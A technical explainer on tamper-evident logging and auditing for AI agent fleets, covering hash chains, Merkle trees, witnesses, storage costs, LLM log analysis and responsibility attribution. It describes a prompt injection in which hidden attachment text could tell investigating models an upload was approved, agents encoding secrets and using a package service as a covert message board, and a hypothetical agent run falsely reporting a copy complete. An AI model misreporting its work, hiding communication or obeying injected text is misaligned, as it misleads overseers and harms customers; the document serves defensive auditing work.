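A hash chain makes each record's digest depend on every record before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte digest, and let ‖ mean joining two values end to end. The digest stored with record rᵢ is then

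hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

If an administrator changes the address in r6, the record no longer matches the stored h₆. If he also replaces h₆, r7 no longer matches h₇, and the same happens with every later record.

But the formula is public, and a laptop can hash a day of the example fleet's records in about a minute. The administrator can therefore change r6 and recompute everything after it. He can also cut off the end of the log, because the first six records of a valid chain also form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges both weaknesses in its current release, where one administrator controls the log and the program that checks it.

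To detect either change, the company has to give the latest digest and the record count to somebody outside the administrator's control. This protects only the records that existed at that point. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) tested this method on a log of 600 entries with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550.

### Forward-secure keys

Putting a secret key into each calculation stops anyone without the key from recomputing the chain. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which HMAC is a standard way of combining a key k with a hash:

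hᵢ = HMACₖ(i ‖ rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

The machine that writes the log needs the key, however, so an intruder who takes over that machine gets it too. Forward security limits the damage by giving each record a new key. After the machine has processed record i, it computes the next key and erases the old one:

kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ)

F computes each key from the one before it. It is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from kᵢ₊₁ to kᵢ. An auditor who has stored the first key safely can compute all the others and check the whole log. Bellare and Yee described this property in a 1997 technical report.

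Suppose an intruder takes over the company's tool gateway at 10:40. The gateway has written about 111,500 records since run 61650's download at 10:17:42, and has replaced its key each time. The intruder can write false entries from 10:40 onwards but can't forge a new version of the download record. Designers of secure logs have accepted since a 1999 paper by Schneier and Kelsey that forward security protects the records a machine wrote before an intrusion, but that nothing can guarantee the accuracy of those it writes afterwards.

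The machine also has to protect its stored tags, the values that the keyed calculation produces. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on systems that store tags in readable form beside the records. An intruder deletes the newest records and restores the tag from just before them, so the shorter log passes the check. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts its stored tags.

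An auditor who holds the first key could also forge the entire log, so a customer in dispute with the company would have to trust the auditor. Digital signatures avoid this because the gateway signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check signatures but not to create them. The customer must get the public key from a reliable source, since a forger can supply a false log with a signature and public key that match it. The system in Beshane's *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) therefore never accepts a key merely because it comes with the log.

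### Merkle trees

To check r5 in a hash chain, the auditor needs every record between r5 and a digest he trusts. In a busy log, that could mean millions of records belonging to other customers. A Merkle tree lets him check one record with very little other data.

Suppose a log has eight records. The software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, which gives four values, then two, then one. The last value is the root. To prove that r5 is in the log, the company gives the auditor r5 and three hashes, covering r6, the pair r7 and r8, and the group r1 to r4. The auditor computes:

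```
a    = H(r5)
b    = H(a ‖ hash of r6)
c    = H(b ‖ hash of r7 and r8)
root = H(hash of r1 to r4 ‖ c)
```

If the result equals the root that the company published earlier, r5 was in the log at that time and hasn't changed since.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. The example fleet writes 7.2 million records a day, and log₂ 7,200,000 is about 22.8, so a proof for one day's log takes 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes. Crosby and Wallach developed efficient trees of this kind for logs in 2009. According to *Right to History* (2026), their proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 KB.

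The company can use such a proof to show customer 1187 the record of the download without showing anyone else's records. The other hashes might still reveal a record's contents if there are only a few possibilities, because the customer could hash each one and compare. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

### Two histories and a witness

A root is useful only if everyone has the same one. Pell's company could build one tree that includes r7 and another that leaves it out, and publish a signed root for each. It could show the first log to its insurer and the second to the customer. Both logs would pass every check described so far. Security researchers call this equivocation, or forking the log.

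Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, addresses this with consistency proofs, which are short lists of hashes showing that today's log contains yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. A witness is an independent party that keeps each root, requires a consistency proof before accepting the next root, and refuses a second root for the same period. The customer and the insurer can each check their root against the witness's. The witness stores one 32-byte root at a time and never sees the records.

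The witness has to be outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the append-only log, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

Sending roots more often gives an administrator less time to remove records unnoticed. If the company sends a root every hour, he has about 42 minutes after run 61650's upload to remove r7, and up to 300,000 records are unprotected at any time. With a root every minute, he has nine seconds, and at most 5,000 records are unprotected.

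### How well these methods perform

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods in one system for agents. Each event has fields for the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the documents and code involved, and who delegated the work. The system leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It puts the events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and links each tree to the one before it by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the root of batch t. It publishes only Rₜ, on a blockchain.

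The researchers took an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the system noticed:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
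| Create a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event could reveal them. These results follow from the mathematics, so they mainly show that the program works as designed. They don't measure how often it would catch a real attacker, who might also delete the records that support the published values or avoid the recorder.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the system was closing a batch and signing its root. One ordinary computer could easily handle the example fleet's 83 actions a second, since recording them would take about 4 milliseconds of every second, plus those 30 milliseconds every 1.2 seconds.

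The structured fields also made searching easier. A text search of the plain log for the safety check that had examined a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the relevant field returned only the correct match. This comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, since a SIEM would normally have parsed the plain log into fields too.

Logging inside the operating system is much harder, because a busy computer can produce records faster than the software can protect them. Nitro logs the requests that programs make to Linux, and each processor core signs its own records so that none has to wait for another. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost 0% to 2.2% of its log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost 31% to 98%. Zhao and colleagues also added Nitro's cryptography to an existing fast logger without redesigning the logger,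 and the combination lost 10% to 52%. If a system drops records under load, an intruder might be able to hide by keeping the machine busy, without altering any records.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

A public blockchain can act as the witness, since thousands of computers keep copies of it and no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed to publish one root and estimated the price on Ethereum and on a cheaper network built on top of it. Applying their prices to the example fleet gives these daily costs:

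| A new root | Roots a day | Cheaper network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 24 | $0.06 | $165 |
| Every minute | 1,440 | $3.30 | $9,900 |
| Every 100 records | 72,000 | $165 | $496,000 |

Fees and exchange rates change constantly, so these are rough figures, but on the cheaper network cost is clearly no obstacle.

The researchers argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree on a witness beforehand. This matters when two companies' agents interact for three minutes and the companies have a dispute a month later. The researchers consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for records within one company. For two companies that already share an auditor, they say a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. They compared these options by argument and did not test the alternatives to a blockchain.

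A timestamping service signs a digest and the current time. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents, uses such timestamps, with a planned switch to the kind that EU law presumes to be intact. That presumption may help more in a European court than a blockchain entry would. But an ordinary timestamp shows only that a root existed at a certain time. The company could get timestamps for two different roots for the same period, so somebody still has to check that each period has only one.

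Using a blockchain also requires some agreement in advance. The customer has to know which blockchain account belongs to Pell's company, or the company could publish a second history from another account. The customer also needs the records and the Merkle proof, which aren't on the blockchain, so the company could lose or withhold them. For most companies, then, an independent witness chosen in the contract would provide nearly everything a blockchain does. A blockchain is better for parties who have no contract or can't agree on anyone to trust.

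### Intact logs with false or missing entries

All these methods protect a record after a program has written it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that program is unreliable. The researchers took a coding agent called aider and modified its harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left a reply from the model out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

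Ordinary software can leave gaps in a log even when no one tampers with the log. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. With one company's model, this or a similar rejection left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs, though every log looked complete.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs, then asked AI models and people to distinguish the altered logs from untouched ones. The most accurate model identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched ones. Another model identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. A majority vote among people identified 37% of the altered logs.

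A simple bug can also make a signed record wrong. CATP puts each tool call into a standard form before hashing it, and its adapter for one coding agent joined the parts of a command with spaces. A command to delete one file named "old report" would therefore produce the same record as a command to delete two files, "old" and "report". Zhou also found that the program for checking CATP's signed receipts did not compare five fields with the log. Until Zhou added the comparisons, the program accepted validly signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to.

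*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026; a different Zhao from Nitro's) proves that cryptography on an agent's own log cannot reveal actions the agent left out. For example, a log may show uploads a and b, each approved by a person. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may also have made upload c without approval and never recorded it. The signed entries, the chain and every root sent to a witness are the same in both cases, so checking them cannot show which one happened.

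An auditor with only that log can therefore never confirm that every upload had approval, but can disprove it by finding one genuine upload that is missing from a complete list of approvals. *Mandato* says an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only mean verifying that nobody has removed records that were once in it.

### Making omissions easier to notice

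Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. If the gateway numbers each of a run's calls before doing anything else, a missing record 6 leaves a gap between 5 and 7. A closing record with the total number of calls makes it possible to detect records missing from the end. But a call that never reaches the gateway gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

The gateway can also save a record before it lets an action proceed. In CATP, the harness sends each proposed action to a separate program, which checks it against the policy, writes the decision to disk and only then returns permission. If the program can't read the policy or save the record, it blocks the action. If nobody has installed a policy, it does nothing. Checking and recording took a median of 85 milliseconds per action on the test computer, which would add about four seconds to a three-minute run with 50 actions.

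Much of the difficulty is in making sure that a record has really reached the disk. Operating systems normally hold new data in memory for a while, and a crash can erase it. Beshane measured both approaches on one machine. When the system didn't wait for the disk, it signed and recorded about 27,200 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it managed about 242 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds, and adding more workers only lengthened the queue. The example fleet would have these needs:

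| Situation | Records a second | Share of the 242 available |
|---|---|---|
| One record per action | 83 | 34% |
| One before and one after each action | 167 | 69% |
| An hour's runs all starting together, one record per action | 1,667 | 690% |

That machine could keep up with the records from a steady fleet, but not with a burst. The company could save several records with one write to disk, as databases do, or divide the fleet among several logs. With several logs, it would no longer have a single numbered sequence.

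If the gateway refuses every action it can't record, a full disk would stop all 300 live runs, and anyone able to fill the disk could shut down the fleet. Elastic instead lets its developers' coding agents keep working when logging fails. A sensible compromise would be to refuse only consequential actions during a logging failure, such as sending customer data outside the company, and let agents continue with actions like reading invoices.

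None of this reveals an action that goes around the gateway. For that, the company has to compare the agent's log with a record made by whoever received the request, and do so in both directions:

| Where the action appears | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Both logs, with matching details | The action happened as recorded |
| Only the receiver's log | The agent's log omitted it, or somebody else used the credential |
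| Only the agent's log | The entry is false, the request never arrived, or the receiver lost its record |

Dai and colleagues tested this by keeping a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the ledger with the harness's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. The result is more convincing because they had fixed the rules before those logs existed. But with only 84 untouched logs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%, which would mean around 5,000 false reports a day across the example fleet's 144,000 daily runs.

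Without good identity records, an auditor may also be unable to resolve a mismatch. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. If each run had its own credential and the mail gateway logged it, the auditor could probably identify the sender.

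In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose linking agents' records so that auditors can detect missing ones. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system keeps delivery receipts. If a message cites an earlier one that is missing from the records, an auditor can detect the gap. Destroying evidence makes the auditor's conclusion less certain but never clears the person or agent responsible. The design works only if nobody steals a signing key and the agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. OpenAI's agents broke the second condition when they used a package service as a message board.

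Different people must also control the two logs. Pell's company runs both the tool gateway and the web proxy, so an administrator with access to both could delete the record of the upload from each log, and comparing the logs would not reveal the deletion. The company can give the logs to separate teams or send roots from each to an outside witness. The server at files.example.net has a third record of the upload, but the attacker probably controls that server, so investigators should not expect to obtain it.

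## Storing and reading millions of records

A customer may complain about run 61650 months after it ended, and the evidence must still exist then. The example fleet writes 7.2 million records a day. Suppose Ruth Pell's company keeps them for 180 days, close to the six months that EU law will require for some AI systems. The company has to decide how much of each record to keep, where to store it, and who or what will read it.

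### What storage costs

A record with the same fields as r5 might take up 2 kilobytes after the SIEM adds its own fields. Saving the prompt and the tool's output as well could raise the average to 40 kilobytes.

| | 2 KB a record | 40 KB a record |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in a day | 14.4 GB | 288 GB |
| Volume in 180 days | 2.6 TB | 52 TB |
| Monthly cost, Sentinel analytics tier | $1,990 | $26,300 |
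| Monthly cost, Sentinel data lake tier | $76 | $1,520 |
| Monthly cost, Amazon S3 Standard | $56 | $1,110 |
| Monthly cost, Amazon S3 Glacier Deep Archive | $5 | $50 |

These costs are for a 30-day month after 180 days of records have built up, at list prices for the eastern United States. UnderDefense, which sells security monitoring, read Microsoft's prices for Sentinel on 20 October 2026. *S3 cost calculator* (Priyanka, 2026) gives Amazon's prices for S3, its file storage service, as of 16 September.

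Sentinel's analytics tier is the SIEM itself, where alert rules run and searches are fast. Microsoft charges $4.30 per gigabyte ingested, or $2.74 if the customer commits to 200 GB a day. Storage is free for 90 days and then costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month. The data lake tier is for records that people search only occasionally. Loading and processing data there costs $0.15 per gigabyte, and storage costs $0.026 per gigabyte a month. Microsoft charges for only a sixth of the gigabytes stored in the data lake.

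The full records therefore cost about 24 times as much in the analytics tier as in S3. About 90% of the analytics bill is for loading the records, so deleting them after 90 days instead of 180 would cut the bill by only a tenth. The analytics tier costs only about 0.6 cents per run, probably less than the run's model usage. But that adds up to $26,300 a month, which a company may hesitate to pay for text that nobody may ever read.

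Published comparisons of the two tiers can be misleading. *Understand New Sentinel Pricing Model with Sentinel Data Lake Tier* (Aaida_Aboobakkar, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community forum, estimates that 10 GB a day kept for two years costs $202.20 a month in the data lake. That total matches the price of storing the data uncompressed. Under Microsoft's six-to-one compression rule, the total would be about $46, plus any processing charges.

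S3 also charges for each file written. If the gateway saved every record as its own file, the writes would cost $1,080 a month, nearly 20 times as much as storing the 2 KB records. Writing one file a minute, each with 5,000 records, would cut this to 22 cents. Small files are even more wasteful in Deep Archive, S3's cheapest and slowest class. According to *Amazon S3*, AWS adds 40 KB of billable metadata to each archived file, which is 20 times the size of a 2 KB record.

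The company can also save space without losing information by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its digest. A model usually processes its whole context again before each action. If every action adds the same amount of text and the gateway saves the whole context each time, a run of 50 actions produces 1,275 pieces of text, of which only 50 are different. Removing the duplicates would cut the text by 96%, and the 40 KB records would average about 3.5 KB. The saving would be smaller if most of the volume came from large tool outputs that the gateway already saved only once.

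### Storing less, and what an investigator loses

Most other savings remove information or make it harder to use:

| Choice | Daily volume | Question the company can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the SIEM, full records in cheaper storage | 288 GB, mostly outside the SIEM | Is another run doing the same thing right now? |
| One summary per run | 0.29 GB | Did the run open the attachment before it downloaded the file? |
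| A 1% random sample of full records | 2.9 GB | Which run downloaded contacts.csv? |
| Digests in place of prompts and outputs | About 14.4 GB | What did the hidden text say? |

Microsoft recommends the analytics tier for identity logs and alerts from individual machines, and the data lake for bulky logs from networks, firewalls and web proxies. Pell's company should be careful with this advice, because its web proxy recorded run 61650's upload. Sentinel doesn't run alert rules on the data lake, so if the company moved its proxy log there, a rule that links a download of customer data to a later upload would stop working. UnderDefense suggests moving only logs that no rule uses.

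An investigator can still search the lake, at half a cent per gigabyte scanned. Searching one day of full records costs $1.44, and searching all 180 days costs $259. Microsoft also lets AI agents search the lake at the same rate. If an agent ran 500 searches during an investigation, they would cost about $130,000 if each covered the whole lake, or $720 if each covered only the relevant day.

At the end of each run, the orchestrator could write a 2 KB summary listing the run's task, owner, tools, files and destinations. Storing these summaries in the analytics tier would cost about $37 a month, and rules could still count activity by owner or destination. But the SIEM would receive each summary only after the run had ended, and a run that crashed might not produce one.

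A summary can also leave out a pattern that nobody expected to matter. According to Elastic, one sign that an attacker is an AI agent is a command repeated seconds after it has succeeded, perhaps because parallel workers aren't coordinated. A summary that lists each command once would omit the repetition.

The log can store just a digest of contacts.csv if the document store keeps old versions for as long as the log is kept. The prompt and the model's output probably exist nowhere else, so the company should save those in full.

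Pell's company could sensibly put the 2 KB records in the analytics tier and the full records in S3, for about $3,100 a month. Alert rules could then use the run, task, tool and destination of every action. They couldn't search the text that the runs had read, but an investigator could retrieve it from S3.

### Why random sampling loses the evidence

Performance monitoring often keeps only a random sample of records because it measures the system as a whole. A 1% sample of the fleet's records contains 72,000 a day, which is plenty for estimating the average delay of a tool call.

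Attribution concerns a particular action. If only one record shows the download of contacts.csv, there is a 99% chance that a 1% sample omits it. If the fleet takes ten harmful actions in a day, there is a 90% chance that the sample omits all ten.

Explaining an action is harder still, because it usually takes several records. Seven records connected Pell's message to the upload. If the software keeps 1% of records and decides on each one separately, the chance of keeping all seven is 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion. Even if it keeps half of all records, the chance is below 1%. Software that decides once for the whole task would keep or lose all seven together, but at 1% it would still lose them 99 times in 100.

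Sampling also defeats the checks for missing records. A gap in the gateway's sequence numbers normally suggests that something is wrong, but in a 1% sample nearly every number is missing. An action that appears only in the receiver's log would no longer be suspicious either.

The company could instead keep all the records of any run that set off an alert and discard most of the others. It would then have good evidence about problems its rules detected, but hardly any about problems that only customers reported. Waiting 30 days before discarding anything would give customers some time to complain, and storing the full records in S3 for that long costs about $185 a month.

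### Personal data and secrets in the log

If the gateway saves every tool output, the log will contain a second copy of customer 1187's contact list. If run 61650 also read the password for the customer database, the log will contain that too. Anyone who can search the log, including analysts without access to the document store, could then read both. If a person asks the company to delete their data, the company also needs to delete it from the log.

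Redaction removes sensitive text before storage. Microsoft's processing charge for the data lake covers redaction, but it is safer for the gateway to redact records before sending them. Software can find card numbers and access keys by their format. It is less reliable with names in ordinary sentences, and it may miss secrets that an agent has encoded, as the agents in the July incident did.

Removing too much can destroy evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly by comparing stolen credentials, which would have been impossible if both logs had contained only the word "redacted". The gateway can replace a long random key with its digest, which is the same in every log but which nobody can feasibly reverse. Phone numbers and short passwords are easier to guess, so the gateway should replace them with keyed digests, which only people with the secret key can compare.

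With field encryption, the gateway encrypts the prompt and output but leaves the time, run, tool and destination readable, so most alert rules still work. If each customer's text has its own key, the company can make the text unreadable by destroying that key. A hash chain calculated from the encrypted text will still pass verification. But an investigator searching for every document that contains "files.example.net" has to decrypt all the documents first.

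The company can also restrict who may read the text. Analysts could open the 2 KB records freely but would need a case number and a colleague's approval to read a prompt, and the system would log each time they read one. The same rules should apply to a language model that reads the log. If another company hosts the model, sending it the text discloses any personal data and passwords in the text to that company.

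### How Hugging Face read its logs

Hugging Face writes in its technical timeline of the July incident that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret." According to its announcement, the company ran language-model agents over the attacker's full log of more than 17,000 events. It used them to reconstruct the timeline, find which credentials the attacker had touched, extract technical traces of the attack, and separate real damage from decoys.

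Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The claim is plausible, because one person spending 30 seconds on each event would need almost 150 hours. But the announcement omits the models' error rate and how much of their work people checked.

The company first tried leading commercial models hosted by other companies, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports the refusals.

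Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. The attacker had split many of its payloads into pieces and encrypted them. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, open models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of these.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model to run on their own servers before they need it, but says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Pell's company could test its chosen model beforehand on the records of an old intrusion.

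### How accurate language models are

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on 51 scenarios using logs from Linux and Windows machines. The models had to decide whether an alert was real and find particular kinds of attacker activity. The researchers divided the logs into chunks of up to 400 lines. These are the combined results from their two datasets:

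| Model | Attacks recognised (of 10) | Harmless chunks flagged (of 166) | Data thefts found (of 7) | False reports of data theft | Moves to another machine found (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 24 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 133 | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 134 | 7 | 37 | 11 |

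The two Gemini models recognised every attack but also flagged 80% of the harmless chunks, so a warning from them was weak evidence of an attack. GPT-5 was much better at judging alerts and finding data theft, the kind of action run 61650 took. But it found only two of the 24 occasions when an attacker moved to another machine, and no model found more than half. The tests included few attacks, and all five models date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

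The test gave the models logs that an alert had already singled out. Using a model to read every record is much harder. If 400 of the example fleet's records fitted in a chunk, a day's log would fill 18,000 chunks, and a model with GPT-5's error rate would wrongly flag about 1,600 of them. The company would do better to use the model on runs that have already attracted attention.

The format of the log also affected the results. The researchers used software to convert the raw logs into a list of links, each showing which program did what to which file or machine. This reduced one five-minute scenario from 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. Llama 4 did better with the compact version on every task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well or better with the raw logs. A company therefore has to test a model on its own records, in the format it plans to use.

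Such tests can give misleading results because of how the answers are scored. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) re-examined a small model that classifies security logs and had a reported accuracy of 68%. One scoring program discarded all of the model's answers because it couldn't read their format. A more tolerant program scored 76% of the same answers as correct. With only 50 examples, the difference between 68% and 76% could easily be chance. But a SIEM could also fail to read a model's answer about an alert, and it should then pass the alert to a person instead of dropping it.

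### Text in a log can mislead the model

Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of programs, scripts or tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation for one harmless log described a scheduled task named "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence.

If a suspicious name makes a harmless program look malicious, an attacker might be able to disguise a harmful program with a dull name such as "invoice-backup". The researchers didn't test attacks designed to mislead the models, so their results don't show how often this would work.

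Prompt injection is a more serious danger. If the company saved the text of run 61650's attachment, a model that investigates the run will read the same hidden instruction. The attacker could also add a sentence telling investigators that the upload was an approved test and the case can be closed. Encryption and tamper-evident storage don't prevent this, because the log is an accurate copy of what the run read.

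The company can limit the damage by giving the analysis model no way to send data out, change records or close cases. It can also require the model to cite a record for every claim, and use ordinary software to check that the record exists and contains the stated time, run and destination. This check would catch an invented approval, because the gateway's policy field would show no approval. It wouldn't reveal records the model ignored, so the company should still use ordinary rules to flag actions such as uploads to unusual addresses.

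Requiring several models to agree might reduce accidental errors. In the compact logs, 350 distinct false alarms came from only one or two of the five models, and 19 came from four or more. But this requirement would also discard real findings that only one model made. It offers less protection against an attacker, who can write text intended to mislead all the models at once.

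## From the log to a responsible agent, person or organisation

Suppose Ruth Pell's company has kept every record unaltered. The company is moving old customer folders into an archive. On 7 October, run 86000 checks the archive copies while run 86100 deletes the originals. At 14:22:10, run 86000 sends run 86100 a message stating that the copy of customer 1187's folder is complete. This is false, because the copying tool had stopped halfway and returned the status "partial". Run 86100 deletes the original 21 seconds later, and the customer loses half its contracts.

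An investigator has three questions, and the log answers only one of them directly:

| Question | Answer | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Which run deleted the folder? | Run 86100 | The document store's log, which contains the run's token |
| What caused the deletion? | Run 86000's false message, and run 86100's failure to look in the archive first, as its instructions required | The provenance graph and the agents' instructions |
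| Who must answer for it? | A person or a company, since both runs had ended by 14:24 | Approvals, contracts and the law |

If the company looked only at the document store's log, it would probably change the clean-up agent, and the checking agent would keep approving failed copies. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only if an auditor can recover the whole chain, from the user through each agent and tool to the service. When several agents produce a result together, the auditor needs a graph of their interactions, because there is no single chain to follow.

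### How well language models find the cause

One way to test whether a mistake caused a failure is to ask what would have happened without it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, make this precise. Let τ be the sequence of actions in a task, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the same sequence with one agent's mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is a "decisive error" if

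Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Run 86000's false message and run 86100's skipped check are both decisive errors, because correcting either one would have saved the folder. When a task has several decisive errors, the researchers count only the earliest, so they would name run 86000 and leave out run 86100.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. A program generated all of these systems except Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours, or just under half an hour per log, marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

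The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
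| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method named the right agent about half the time, but no method found the right step much more often than guessing would. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. Two models designed for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not reliably do better.

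The methods were more useful for finding patterns across incidents. All three correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that most often made the decisive error. A company could therefore treat a model's answer about one incident as a lead to check, and use its answers about hundreds of incidents to decide which type of agent to fix.

Who&When is also easier than a real investigation in some ways. Only one agent acts at a time, while the example fleet has 300 runs active at once. The failures in Who&When are failed attempts to answer research questions, and nobody is trying to hide anything, whereas some of the fleet's incidents will involve an attacker.

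Du and Chen repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, a model that anyone can download. Its best scores were 51% for identifying the agent and 34% for identifying the step. The improvement in identifying the step is probably smaller than it looks, because the earlier averages give half the weight to Magentic-One's longer logs, which are a minority of the dataset.

Other recent work relies less on reading logs. Du and Chen describe one method that trains a model on deliberately inserted faults, and others that change one step, replay the task and check whether the failure disappears. Replaying gives much stronger evidence than a model's assessment of a log, but changing one step at a time can miss shared causes. If two runs had both sent run 86100 the same false message, removing either message alone would not have saved the folder.

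### How Audita grades responsibility

Audita, which Du and Chen published in August 2026, is a system designed for cases with shared causes. Besides the signature and citations that help auditors to detect missing records, each message states the effect its sender intends, such as "folder 1187 deleted", so that the software can check later whether this happened. After an incident, the analysis has five steps:

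1. The operator defines the harmful outcome, for example that the original folder is gone and no complete copy exists. The software follows the citations back from that outcome.
2. It discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It searches for the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the outcome. A change can remove a message or supply one that an agent should have sent.
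4. It replays the incident with each set of changes, and drops any supposed cause that makes no difference.
5. It compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties that the operator registered beforehand.

The third step produces a grade between 0 and 1. Let X be a smallest set of changes that prevents the outcome, and let W be the set of other facts that the test has to hold fixed. Each cause in X then gets the grade

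ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where the bars mean the number of items in a set. An agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any cause it contributed to. In the simplest cases W is empty, and the grades for the deleted folder would be:

| What happened | Grade |
|---|---|
| One run sent a false message and another skipped its check | 1 for each, because correcting either would have saved the folder |
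| Two runs sent the same false message, and either message would have been enough | ½ for each |
| A run sent a false message that never arrived | 0 |

The grades needn't add up to 1, so the company couldn't use them to divide a bill. They measure how much each agent mattered to the outcome, not whether it did anything wrong. To assess wrongdoing, Audita follows the structure of negligence law and reports which duties applied to the agent, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. It classes an agent as culpable only if the agent breached a duty and helped to cause the outcome.

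### The guarantee for agents that followed the rules

Du and Chen prove that Audita can't find an agent culpable if the agent's own signed conduct complied with every listed duty. An attacker can still make such an agent a cause of harm. For instance, if nobody had told run 86100 to look in the archive, an attacker controlling run 86000 could make run 86100 delete any folder by sending it a false message. Audita would give run 86100 a grade of 1 but find no breach. It would also identify the run that had put run 86100 in that position by departing from its declared policy.

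The guarantee depends on the quality of the list of duties. When the researchers changed the duties but not the facts in their test incidents, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If run 86100 had no duty to check the archive, the people who wrote its instructions should be held responsible instead. An agent can also follow every rule, reason carefully and still be wrong. Du and Chen prove that where such mistakes are possible, no test based only on the agents' records can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

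The proofs assume that the signing keys are secure, that the record of the agents' messages is complete, and that the operator can replay the incident exactly. Exact replay requires fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and running one replay at a time. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't do this, so it has to repeat the replay many times and compare how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause.

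Audita accepts a cause in this situation only if the difference is at least δ + 2ε, where δ is the smallest effect the operator cares about and ε allows for chance:

ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

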